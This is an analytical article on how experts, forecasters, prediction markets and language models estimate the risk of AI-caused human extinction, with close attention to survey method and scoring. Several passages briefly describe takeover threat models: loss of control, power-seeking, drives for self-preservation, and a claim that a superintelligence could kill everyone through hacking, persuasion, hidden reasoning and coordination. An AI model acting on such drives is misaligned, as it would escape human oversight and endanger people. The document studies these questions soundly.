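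| The lowest falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 23% | 5% | 2.5% |

The median stays the same under both changes. The mean barely moves when the lowest estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.001%. The geometric mean of odds shifts substantially under both changes because it treats that fall as a large disagreement, which it is in the sense that one estimate is a hundred times the other.

A journalist reporting what a typical researcher thinks should use the median. The mean suits someone who needs a single probability and believes the five researchers are equally likely to have given the right one. She gives each answer a weight of 20% and gets 23% by the law of total probability. But she should admit that most of that figure comes from the researcher who said 90%.

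The geometric mean of odds responds to new evidence as a single person's odds would. If all five people read a report that doubles their odds, the pooled odds also double, whereas the odds implied by the arithmetic mean rise only from about 0.30 to 0.39. The geometric mean's weakness is that a single answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled odds zero. In 2023 roughly one respondent in twenty, or more, answered 0% or very close to it, so an analyst would have to replace the zeros with some small number, and the result would depend on the number chosen.

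To estimate when HLMI will arrive, AI Impacts asks each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fits a smooth curve to them, and then averages all the respondents' curves. In the 2023 survey, the average curve passes 50% in 2047. That year isn't the median of the years that individual researchers would name, and a minority who expect HLMI very early or very late can shift it.

### Do the questions presuppose danger?

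In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that the questions presuppose danger. This could inflate the results. A researcher who has never thought about human extinction and is asked for its probability may find zero overconfident and 1% dismissive, and choose 5% as a modest way to say "probably not". Some respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, and some rate how much concern each of eleven troubling scenarios deserves.

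Grace answered the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, pointing out that the result doesn't depend on one loaded question. Of the four wordings in the table above, three gave a median of 5% and one gave 10%. The five-outcome question supports her case best because it offers respondents an extremely good outcome on the same terms as an extremely bad one, so its median of 5% is hard to attribute to wording that mentions only disaster.

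Her reply works better for the median than for the rest of the distribution. The balanced question had a much lower mean, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% was nine percentage points lower. All four wordings also appeared in the same questionnaire, so their agreement can't rule out an influence from the questionnaire as a whole. Work by other teams is a better test. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers a similar five-outcome question. The medians for the first four outcomes were close to those from 2016, but the median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

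In a study that Portfolio describes, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a person can consistently give extinction a 5% chance and worry more about fraud or unemployment, which are much more likely and already under way. But it suggests that many researchers who give extinction a substantial probability don't think about it much, and that their estimates are therefore less considered than they look.

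In 2024, 83% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey said that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77% said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. For two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals, the figures were 46% and 43%. Scientific American reports the complaint that focusing on speculative dangers draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights, but the survey's respondents don't seem to have been distracted in this way.

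In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents also estimated how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. They rated "take actions to attain power", the trait on which Carlsmith's argument depends, as the least likely. It was the only trait with a median estimate below an even chance.

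### Who chooses to reply

Most researchers invited to these surveys don't respond. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader noted that the response rate in 2023 was 15%. She suspected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk were less likely to open the survey, and that their answers would have differed from the respondents'.

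Simple arithmetic shows how much room this leaves. In 2024 about one in ten replied, and 51% of the people who answered an extinction question gave at least 10%. If everyone who ignored the email would have given less than 10%, the share among all the invited researchers would be only about 5%. If every one of them would have given 10% or more, it would be about 95%. Neither extreme is believable. But suppose the silent majority were just half as likely as the respondents to say 10% or more. The share would then be

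(10% × 51%) + (90% × 25.5%) ≈ 28%,

and the median for the whole group would be below 10%.

Grace and colleagues checked for nonresponse bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about characteristics they could look up for people who never replied, but those don't include opinions about extinction. If worried and unworried researchers of the same age, country and career stage replied at different rates, the check would miss it. Many respondents blamed public concern on misunderstandings, which is some evidence that the sample isn't full of alarmed people, but it doesn't show what the 85% who didn't respond think.

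Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts gets addresses for its surveys, as Portfolio notes. These researchers see the most advanced systems first. It is unknown whether including more of them would raise or lower the figures, since the companies employ both safety specialists and people who think the danger is exaggerated.

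Who is surveyed affects some answers much more than others. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a survey with a larger share of them would produce an earlier date. Seniority made little difference to the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome.

### Other groups of experts

People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, before a summit on existential security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 leaders and prominent thinkers who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033.

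The 2100 deadline should, if anything, make the safety leaders' figures lower than those of AI Impacts' respondents, who mostly had no deadline. The gap therefore comes from differences between the two groups or from the 14 months between the surveys. Safety leaders have spent years on the question, while a typical conference author may have spent a few minutes. But people who already think the risk is high are more likely to choose a career in AI safety and to attend such a summit. Both explanations are probably true, and the survey can't separate them. Treating 25% as the informed view and the conference authors' 10% as the ignorant one would be as misleading as dismissing the safety leaders because they are worried.

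Selection effects are even stronger in personal interviews. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech news site SMARTmania, describes the non-profit Palisade Research's video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at the first two, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more and considers that absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented and that people with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview. The interviews show that some people inside the companies hold such views, but they don't measure how many do.

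Other surveys ask researchers which outcome they expect rather than how probable it is. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors in which 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", and 2% were extremely pessimistic. A year earlier, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The second group may not be much gloomier than the first, because people can call a catastrophe plausible without thinking it likely. A professor who gives catastrophe a 10% chance could call herself somewhat optimistic in the first survey and agree with the statement in the second.

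The publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, and 9.7% expected it to be extremely negative. The 9.7% is a share of researchers, while the similar figure from AI Impacts, a median of 10%, is a probability. If everyone in a survey gave catastrophe a 10% chance and prosperity a 60% chance, the share expecting catastrophe would be zero.

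Nearly two thirds of the Cybernews respondents still found it plausible that a system that can improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, with 30.4% calling this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. With about a hundred respondents, chance alone could shift each of these two percentages by nearly ten points, even if the researchers had been picked at random.

### The same question put to 241 language models

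In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general extinction question, word for word. Each model had to give a probability with a 90% confidence range, a brief explanation, and the most likely of four causes. Kauk repeated each query five times at every level of reasoning effort the model offered.

The models' median answer was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times as large as that of the models' answers.

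Kauk doesn't regard the models' 241 answers as independent judgements, even though they nearly agree. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, which include published expert surveys and probably this question with its answers. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Developers also train their models to respond in certain ways, which could push the answers closer together. A model's output may therefore be roughly an average of what people have written about AI risk, and Kauk warns that such answers can suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

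Averaging many estimates improves accuracy only to the extent that their errors differ. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average of all 241 would be about as reliable as the average of two independent estimates. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is probably high because the models share training text. Human researchers also read each other's papers, so a survey of 1,580 people contains fewer than 1,580 independent opinions.

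The match with the researchers' latest median of 10% may be a coincidence. Half of the models came out before 5 March 2026, six months before AI Impacts published that result, so their training data can't have included the published survey. Their answers could reflect older figures, such as the median of 5% and the mean of 16%, or the estimates of well-known individuals.

Some of the patterns are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. More reasoning barely changed the best guess but raised the upper end of the range. Newer models' estimates were closer together but no higher. Kauk considers it possible that capable models draw partly on some knowledge of their own abilities, but says the results don't show this. Newer models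 may just share more of their training text. He suggests training a model without any published estimates to see whether it still gives a similar answer.

The models' answers agreed even more about the cause, with 88% naming loss of control. This doesn't mean loss of control has an 88% probability of being the cause, since a model that assigned it 40% and each of the other three causes 20% would name it every time.

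## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and prediction markets

AI Impacts cannot check whether researchers' answers to its questions about extinction are right. In a forecasting tournament, people state probabilities, argue about them and revise them, and the organisers score the forecasts once the answers are known. An expert panel surveys the same people repeatedly, and a prediction market lets people bet on the answers. All three methods work well for questions that can be settled within a few years, but most questions about the outcome of AGI cannot be settled that soon.

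### Scoring a forecast

A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a woman gives a bill a 70% chance of passing. If it passes, her score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it fails, her score is 0.7², or 0.49. Given what she believes, she should expect a score of

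(70% × 0.09) + (30% × 0.49) = 0.21.

If she exaggerated and said 100%, she would score 0 if the bill passed and 1 if it failed, for an expected score of 0.30. The rule therefore rewards her for saying what she thinks.

The Brier score is much less useful for rare events. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 3% chance, another gives it 0.4%, and it doesn't happen, their scores are 0.0009 and 0.000016. The second forecaster wins by less than a thousandth of a point, so a single question about an election could reverse their ranking.

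### Four months of argument in 2022

The best-known tournament on human extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and answered dozens of shorter-term questions. Roughly half were superforecasters and the rest were experts in relevant fields. They refined their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons, and they could win money for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that this design would combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce estimates both groups could accept.

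In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts about AI from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
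| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The tournament defined extinction as the second event, which the experts thought was about eight times as likely by 2100 as the superforecasters did. This definition excluded permanent disempowerment, so the experts' 3% isn't directly comparable with the 5% from AI Impacts' surveys, which includes it. Even the superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, though they thought it was about half as likely to kill a tenth of humanity.

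Four months of discussion barely changed participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is because people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

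The format may be partly to blame. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled that a single initial forecast took about 90 minutes and that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another had wanted live calls instead of comment threads. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

The experts who took part were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. The experts' 3% estimate therefore can't represent the views of AI researchers in general.

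Another finding casts doubt on everyone's figures. When the institute surveyed the public, people who gave their answers as odds ("1 in 50,000") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. One commenter on the announcement suggested that percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99, while odds remind them of lotteries. An institute employee expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants, who are more used to probabilities or had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but even if the effect were a thousand times weaker, estimates given as odds and as percentages would still differ by a factor of a thousand.

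### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Scored as answers to a yes-or-no question, these forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

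Over all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The experts were further off about clean energy. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the real figure was $7.50. The experts may have tended to expect fast technological progress of every kind, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

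Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two very simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits these methods. But a forecast of no change would also be correct every year before an extinction, so its success on these questions is no evidence about extinction.

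### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose median AGI date of 2050 was an earlier example of a conditional forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers, alongside 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. It is due to run until 2028. Sarma and colleagues note that surveying the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise, which is hard when each edition of a survey samples different people.

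The professional groups in LEAP gave similar forecasts, even though economists have a reputation for scepticism about AI and staff at AI companies have one for enthusiasm. Opinions vary widely within each group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and the rest to each person's own uncertainty.

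In spring 2026, the superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. Both medians assume the same condition, which each group gave an 80% chance. Under that condition, the experts gave AGI by 2039 a 25% chance, or 20% overall. The leaders of AI companies expect AGI much sooner. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

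The panel also compared AI's likely effect by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be a "technology of the century", like electricity, a 24% chance that it would be a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture, and an 11% chance that its effect would be on the scale of the rise of humans. Both experts and superforecasters gave larger effects more probability than they had nine months earlier, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same question. The superforecasters' estimates shifted about twice as far, which brought the two groups closer together.

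### Benchmarks that outran the forecasts

Like the tournament's participants, LEAP's experts have underestimated AI progress on at least one test. In late 2025, they forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

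That conclusion is reasonable, but this one result is weaker than it looks. The test had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. According to a note beneath the institute's post, earlier models had solved one problem each and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the total for AI systems taken together from 20% to 33%, a smaller jump than the one from any single earlier model to GPT-5.2.

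A forecast from spring 2026 suggests the same. The median expert expected that by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours in May, before the survey closed.

These misses suggest that the panel's AGI dates may be too late. It is hard to say by how much, because programming tests measure only a small part of what LEAP's strict definition of AGI requires.

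### A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers under two scenarios for 2030: slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

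| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each row gives the risk under one kind of progress, so the overall probability also depends on how likely each kind is. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, and treats everything else as slow, would put the risk by 2100 at (25% × 10%) + (75% × 2%), or 4%. AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a very similar event a 12% chance without assuming rapid progress, which is higher than the 10% that LEAP experts gave when assuming it. LEAP's broader range of experts may explain much of the difference.

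The median expert also put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The forecasters considered faster progress dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt protective laws.

They considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

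Another expert panel defined catastrophe far more loosely, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A million deaths is about 0.01% of humanity, so LEAP's threshold for deaths is roughly 800 times higher. The panel's results were far more alarming. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that the experts consider 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to become catastrophic within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the panel used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. This limits the pressure to conform, but nobody scores the answers.

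The 18 risks overlap, since one cyberattack on a power grid could count under several headings, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would have an 85% chance of happening within five years. In LEAP, the median expert's answers imply only about a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. But the Queensland figures also assume that nobody takes action, and with enough overlap between the risks, the two panels' estimates could be consistent.

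### The five worlds, put to crowds

Forecasters and traders have also compared whole outcomes, using the five worlds from Aaronson and Barak. Metaculus lets people submit probabilities and combines them. Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money, and the price of an outcome serves as its probability. It has two markets on the five worlds, both running until 2150. The site's moderators will choose the winner of *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, and the market's creator will choose the winner of *Which AI future will we get?*

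| World | Metaculus forecasters, November 2025 | Market settled by moderators, December 2025 | Market settled by its creator, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futurama | 30.6% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.4% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 19% | 38% | 19% |
| AI-Fizzle | 26% together with Paperclipalypse | 10% | 6% |
| Paperclipalypse | 26% together with AI-Fizzle | 7% | 30% |

The two Manifold markets were on nearly the same question, yet traders put extinction at 7% in one and 30% in the other. The prices were taken seven months apart, so part of the gap could be a real change of opinion. But Futurama and AI-Dystopia each had the same price in both markets. Singularia and Paperclipalypse, the two worlds in which AI no longer needs humans, added up to 45% in one market and 49% in the other. Almost all of the disagreement was therefore about whether such an AI would be kind.

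The forecasters on Metaculus thought AI-Dystopia far more likely than the traders did. The forecasters' deadline is 2050, a century before the traders', which leaves less time for a superintelligence to appear. It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the deadline and how much from who took part.

### Why nobody gets rich by being right in 2150

Prediction markets are supposed to be accurate because anyone who spots a wrong price can make money by correcting it. This incentive depends on being paid reasonably soon. Suppose a trader is certain that humans will survive and sees extinction priced at 30%. She can buy a "no" share for $70 and collect $100 in 2150, but that 43% profit comes to only about 0.3% a year over 125 years. She would do better with almost any other bet, so she has little reason to correct the price. The incentive is weak even for a payment in 2050. At an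 interest rate of 5%, $100 is worth about $30 today if paid in 25 years and about 22 cents if paid in 125 years.

A trader who expects extinction has an even worse problem, because a "yes" share pays out only when nobody is left to spend the money. If traders cared only about the final payment, the share's price would fall towards zero however likely they thought extinction was. But some people bet to express an opinion, and others buy because they expect to sell at a higher price, a reason one trader gave in the Manifold comments. Those who plan to sell need to predict what other people will think in a year or two, which isn't the same as predicting the future of AI.

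Resolving these questions is another difficulty. The creator of the second market plans to use its final prices as a guide to the right answer, so a mistaken price could contribute to a wrong resolution. He admits that the market is "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market". One commenter on the Manifold page joked that an AI-Dystopia would force the market to resolve as Singularia.

Using points instead of money doesn't solve the problem for tournaments. If humans survive, each forecaster's Brier score on extinction is the square of the probability she gave, so a forecast of 0% gets the best possible score. If humans don't survive, there are no scores. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore say 0% even if she believed the probability was 50%.

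The 2022 tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring for its questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. The method gives people a reason to think carefully about a question that won't resolve for decades. But it rewards them for knowing what a group believes, even if the group is wrong.

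The highest scorers gave lower estimates of the risk. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. For readers who trust the method, this is a reason to favour the lower figures. However, Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. The figure for the top AI experts also comes from only five people.

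LEAP settles some of its questions by having the panel vote on the answer later, which has caused at least one misunderstanding. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. Readers pointed out that the experts had been predicting what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of the world in 2030. An expert who thought rapid progress almost impossible, but expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", would still answer 23%. The institute corrected its wording in November 2025.

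### What a good record can show

A good short-term record shows skill. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. But the end of the century was 78 years away when the tournament took place, about 95 times as far as 300 days. Karger and colleagues accept that even skilled forecasters are limited in anticipating rare or unprecedented events.

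The most direct evidence comes from the tournament's 38 resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on these short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Accuracy therefore gave no reason to side with the participants who were most worried about extinction or with those who were least worried.

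The superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI test results suggest that they expected AGI too late, but do not show whether AGI would be dangerous. After the tournament, the organisers asked what the chance of human extinction by 2100 would be if AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption, and the experts gave 6% instead of 2%. So if both groups became convinced that AGI was coming soon, the experts would probably still think extinction several times as likely as the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute later organised a debate in which sceptics and worried experts were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of existential catastrophe. The institute expected that learning the answer to one of the best short-term cruxes identified in the debate would narrow that gap by only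 about one point.

AI systems may soon make ordinary forecasts cheap and plentiful. In late 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that superforecasters still beat the best language model they tested on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark; the model's Brier score was 0.101. By July 2026, the institute judged in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up. In a separate contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots, but Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found the margin far too small to be statistically significant.

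AI systems' skill at forecasting doesn't necessarily carry over to questions about AGI, many of which are conditional. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that in November 2026 specialists still thought they were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. An AI system's estimate of the chance of extinction also can't be scored, for the same reason a human's can't.

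More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Both groups would score poorly if he has, the superforecasters more so, but their Brier scores would barely differ if he has not (0.0001 for the superforecasters and 0.0081 for the experts).

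## Why informed people give such different figures

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that Hubinger was giving his personal view and considers the risk from today's models low.

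Other experts soon gave differing views. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed a "not unreasonable" estimate, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop", and Gary Marcus said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills every human. In October, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) put the chance that everyone dies at about 50%.

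Some critics suspect that AI companies give high figures to advertise their products' power or to seek rules that would burden smaller rivals. That theory fits Coxon badly, since he left two months before he would have received his shares. A speaker's motives are also weak evidence about whether an estimate is right, and AI investors have motives to give low figures too.

### Which figures can be compared

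The table lists what each person was predicting, as far as their published statements show. The figures for Elon Musk and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy come from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and Dario Amodei's comes from its *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hinton's deadline comes from *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). The figure for Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent sceptic, comes from Sizzltek Wiki, which mirrors Wikipedia's list of such estimates.

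| Person | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | Not given | Not given |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None, but mostly because of the next few to ten years | None |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | Not given |
| Musk | About 20% | "Doom", undefined | Not given | Not given |
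| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years | None |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | None |
| LeCun | Under 0.01% | "Doom", undefined | Not given | Not given |
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former alignment chief, who joined its board in September 2026 | None, but he "expects" it | Permanent loss of control | Not given | Someone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment |

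Only Irving, Hinton and Hubinger clearly predict the same event, and they may disagree less than their figures suggest. "Over 10%" sets no upper limit, so someone whose estimate is 50% could truthfully say it. Hinton's deadline is also 20 years later than Hubinger's. Someone who accepts 10% for the first decade and 15% for all three decades must think that two thirds of the danger falls in the first. If humanity gets through that decade, their estimate for the next two is (15% − 10%) ÷ 90%, or about 6%.

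Amodei's 25% could include disasters that most people survive, so it is compatible with a much lower estimate of extinction. Christiano's statement is conditional on someone building superintelligence in the way he describes, and it doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is. Yampolskiy and LeCun leave their terms just as vague, but Yampolskiy's odds are about a hundred million times LeCun's, and different choices of event or deadline could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

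Published lists often leave out these differences. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) lists estimates of the probability of extinction through loss of control, but notes that Amodei's includes deliberate misuse. The year of an estimate can also matter as much as who made it. The same paper gives Dan Hendrycks's estimate as 20% in 2021 and 80% in 2023.

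### One person, two figures

Amadori and colleagues give Hinton's estimate as 50%, while Sizzltek Wiki lists "more than 50%" as his independent impression and 10–20% as his view with all things considered. The first of the wiki's figures is what he concludes from the arguments himself, and the second allows for other experts' disagreement. If someone's own estimate is 50% and her colleagues' is 5%, and she gives hers a weight of one fifth and theirs four fifths, she would report 14%. Two people who agree completely about AI can therefore give very different figures if only one of them defers to colleagues. Axios reports that Hinton calls such numbers a "wild guess".

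Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Ukrainian news article in Russian, quotes Irving as saying that he used to give a range of 10% to 90% because he couldn't be more precise. He later decided that the honest thing was to take the middle, which is how he arrived at 50%.

Irving's figure therefore mainly reflects how little anyone knows, and it depends mostly on the range he chose. If he had started from 0.1% to 50%, the ordinary midpoint would be about 25%, while the midpoint in odds (the geometric mean) would be about 3%. His reasons for choosing his range, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises, are more interesting than the 50%. He thinks a superintelligence would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents. All four are close to what companies already train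 AI systems to do.

### Tool or agent

Experts might also disagree because many of them have never studied the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with a survey of 111 people who work on or study AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% (about ten people) were safety researchers.

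The respondents rated how well they knew various terms and how much they agreed with nine statements. The table shows five of the statements, with average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share of all who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
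| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Field found two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off, and that others exaggerate the danger. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop its own drives, and they think researchers should worry about catastrophe. The groups in the table differ much more about whether people could switch AI off than about whether it will develop such drives. Many academics seem to expect AI systems to resist control in some way but doubt that the systems would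 succeed.

Most respondents knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the idea behind most arguments about power-seeking. Those who knew such terms were more worried. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

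Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement, but his data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23²). Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers also knew somewhat less than others about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could attribute their worry to unfamiliarity with that subject.

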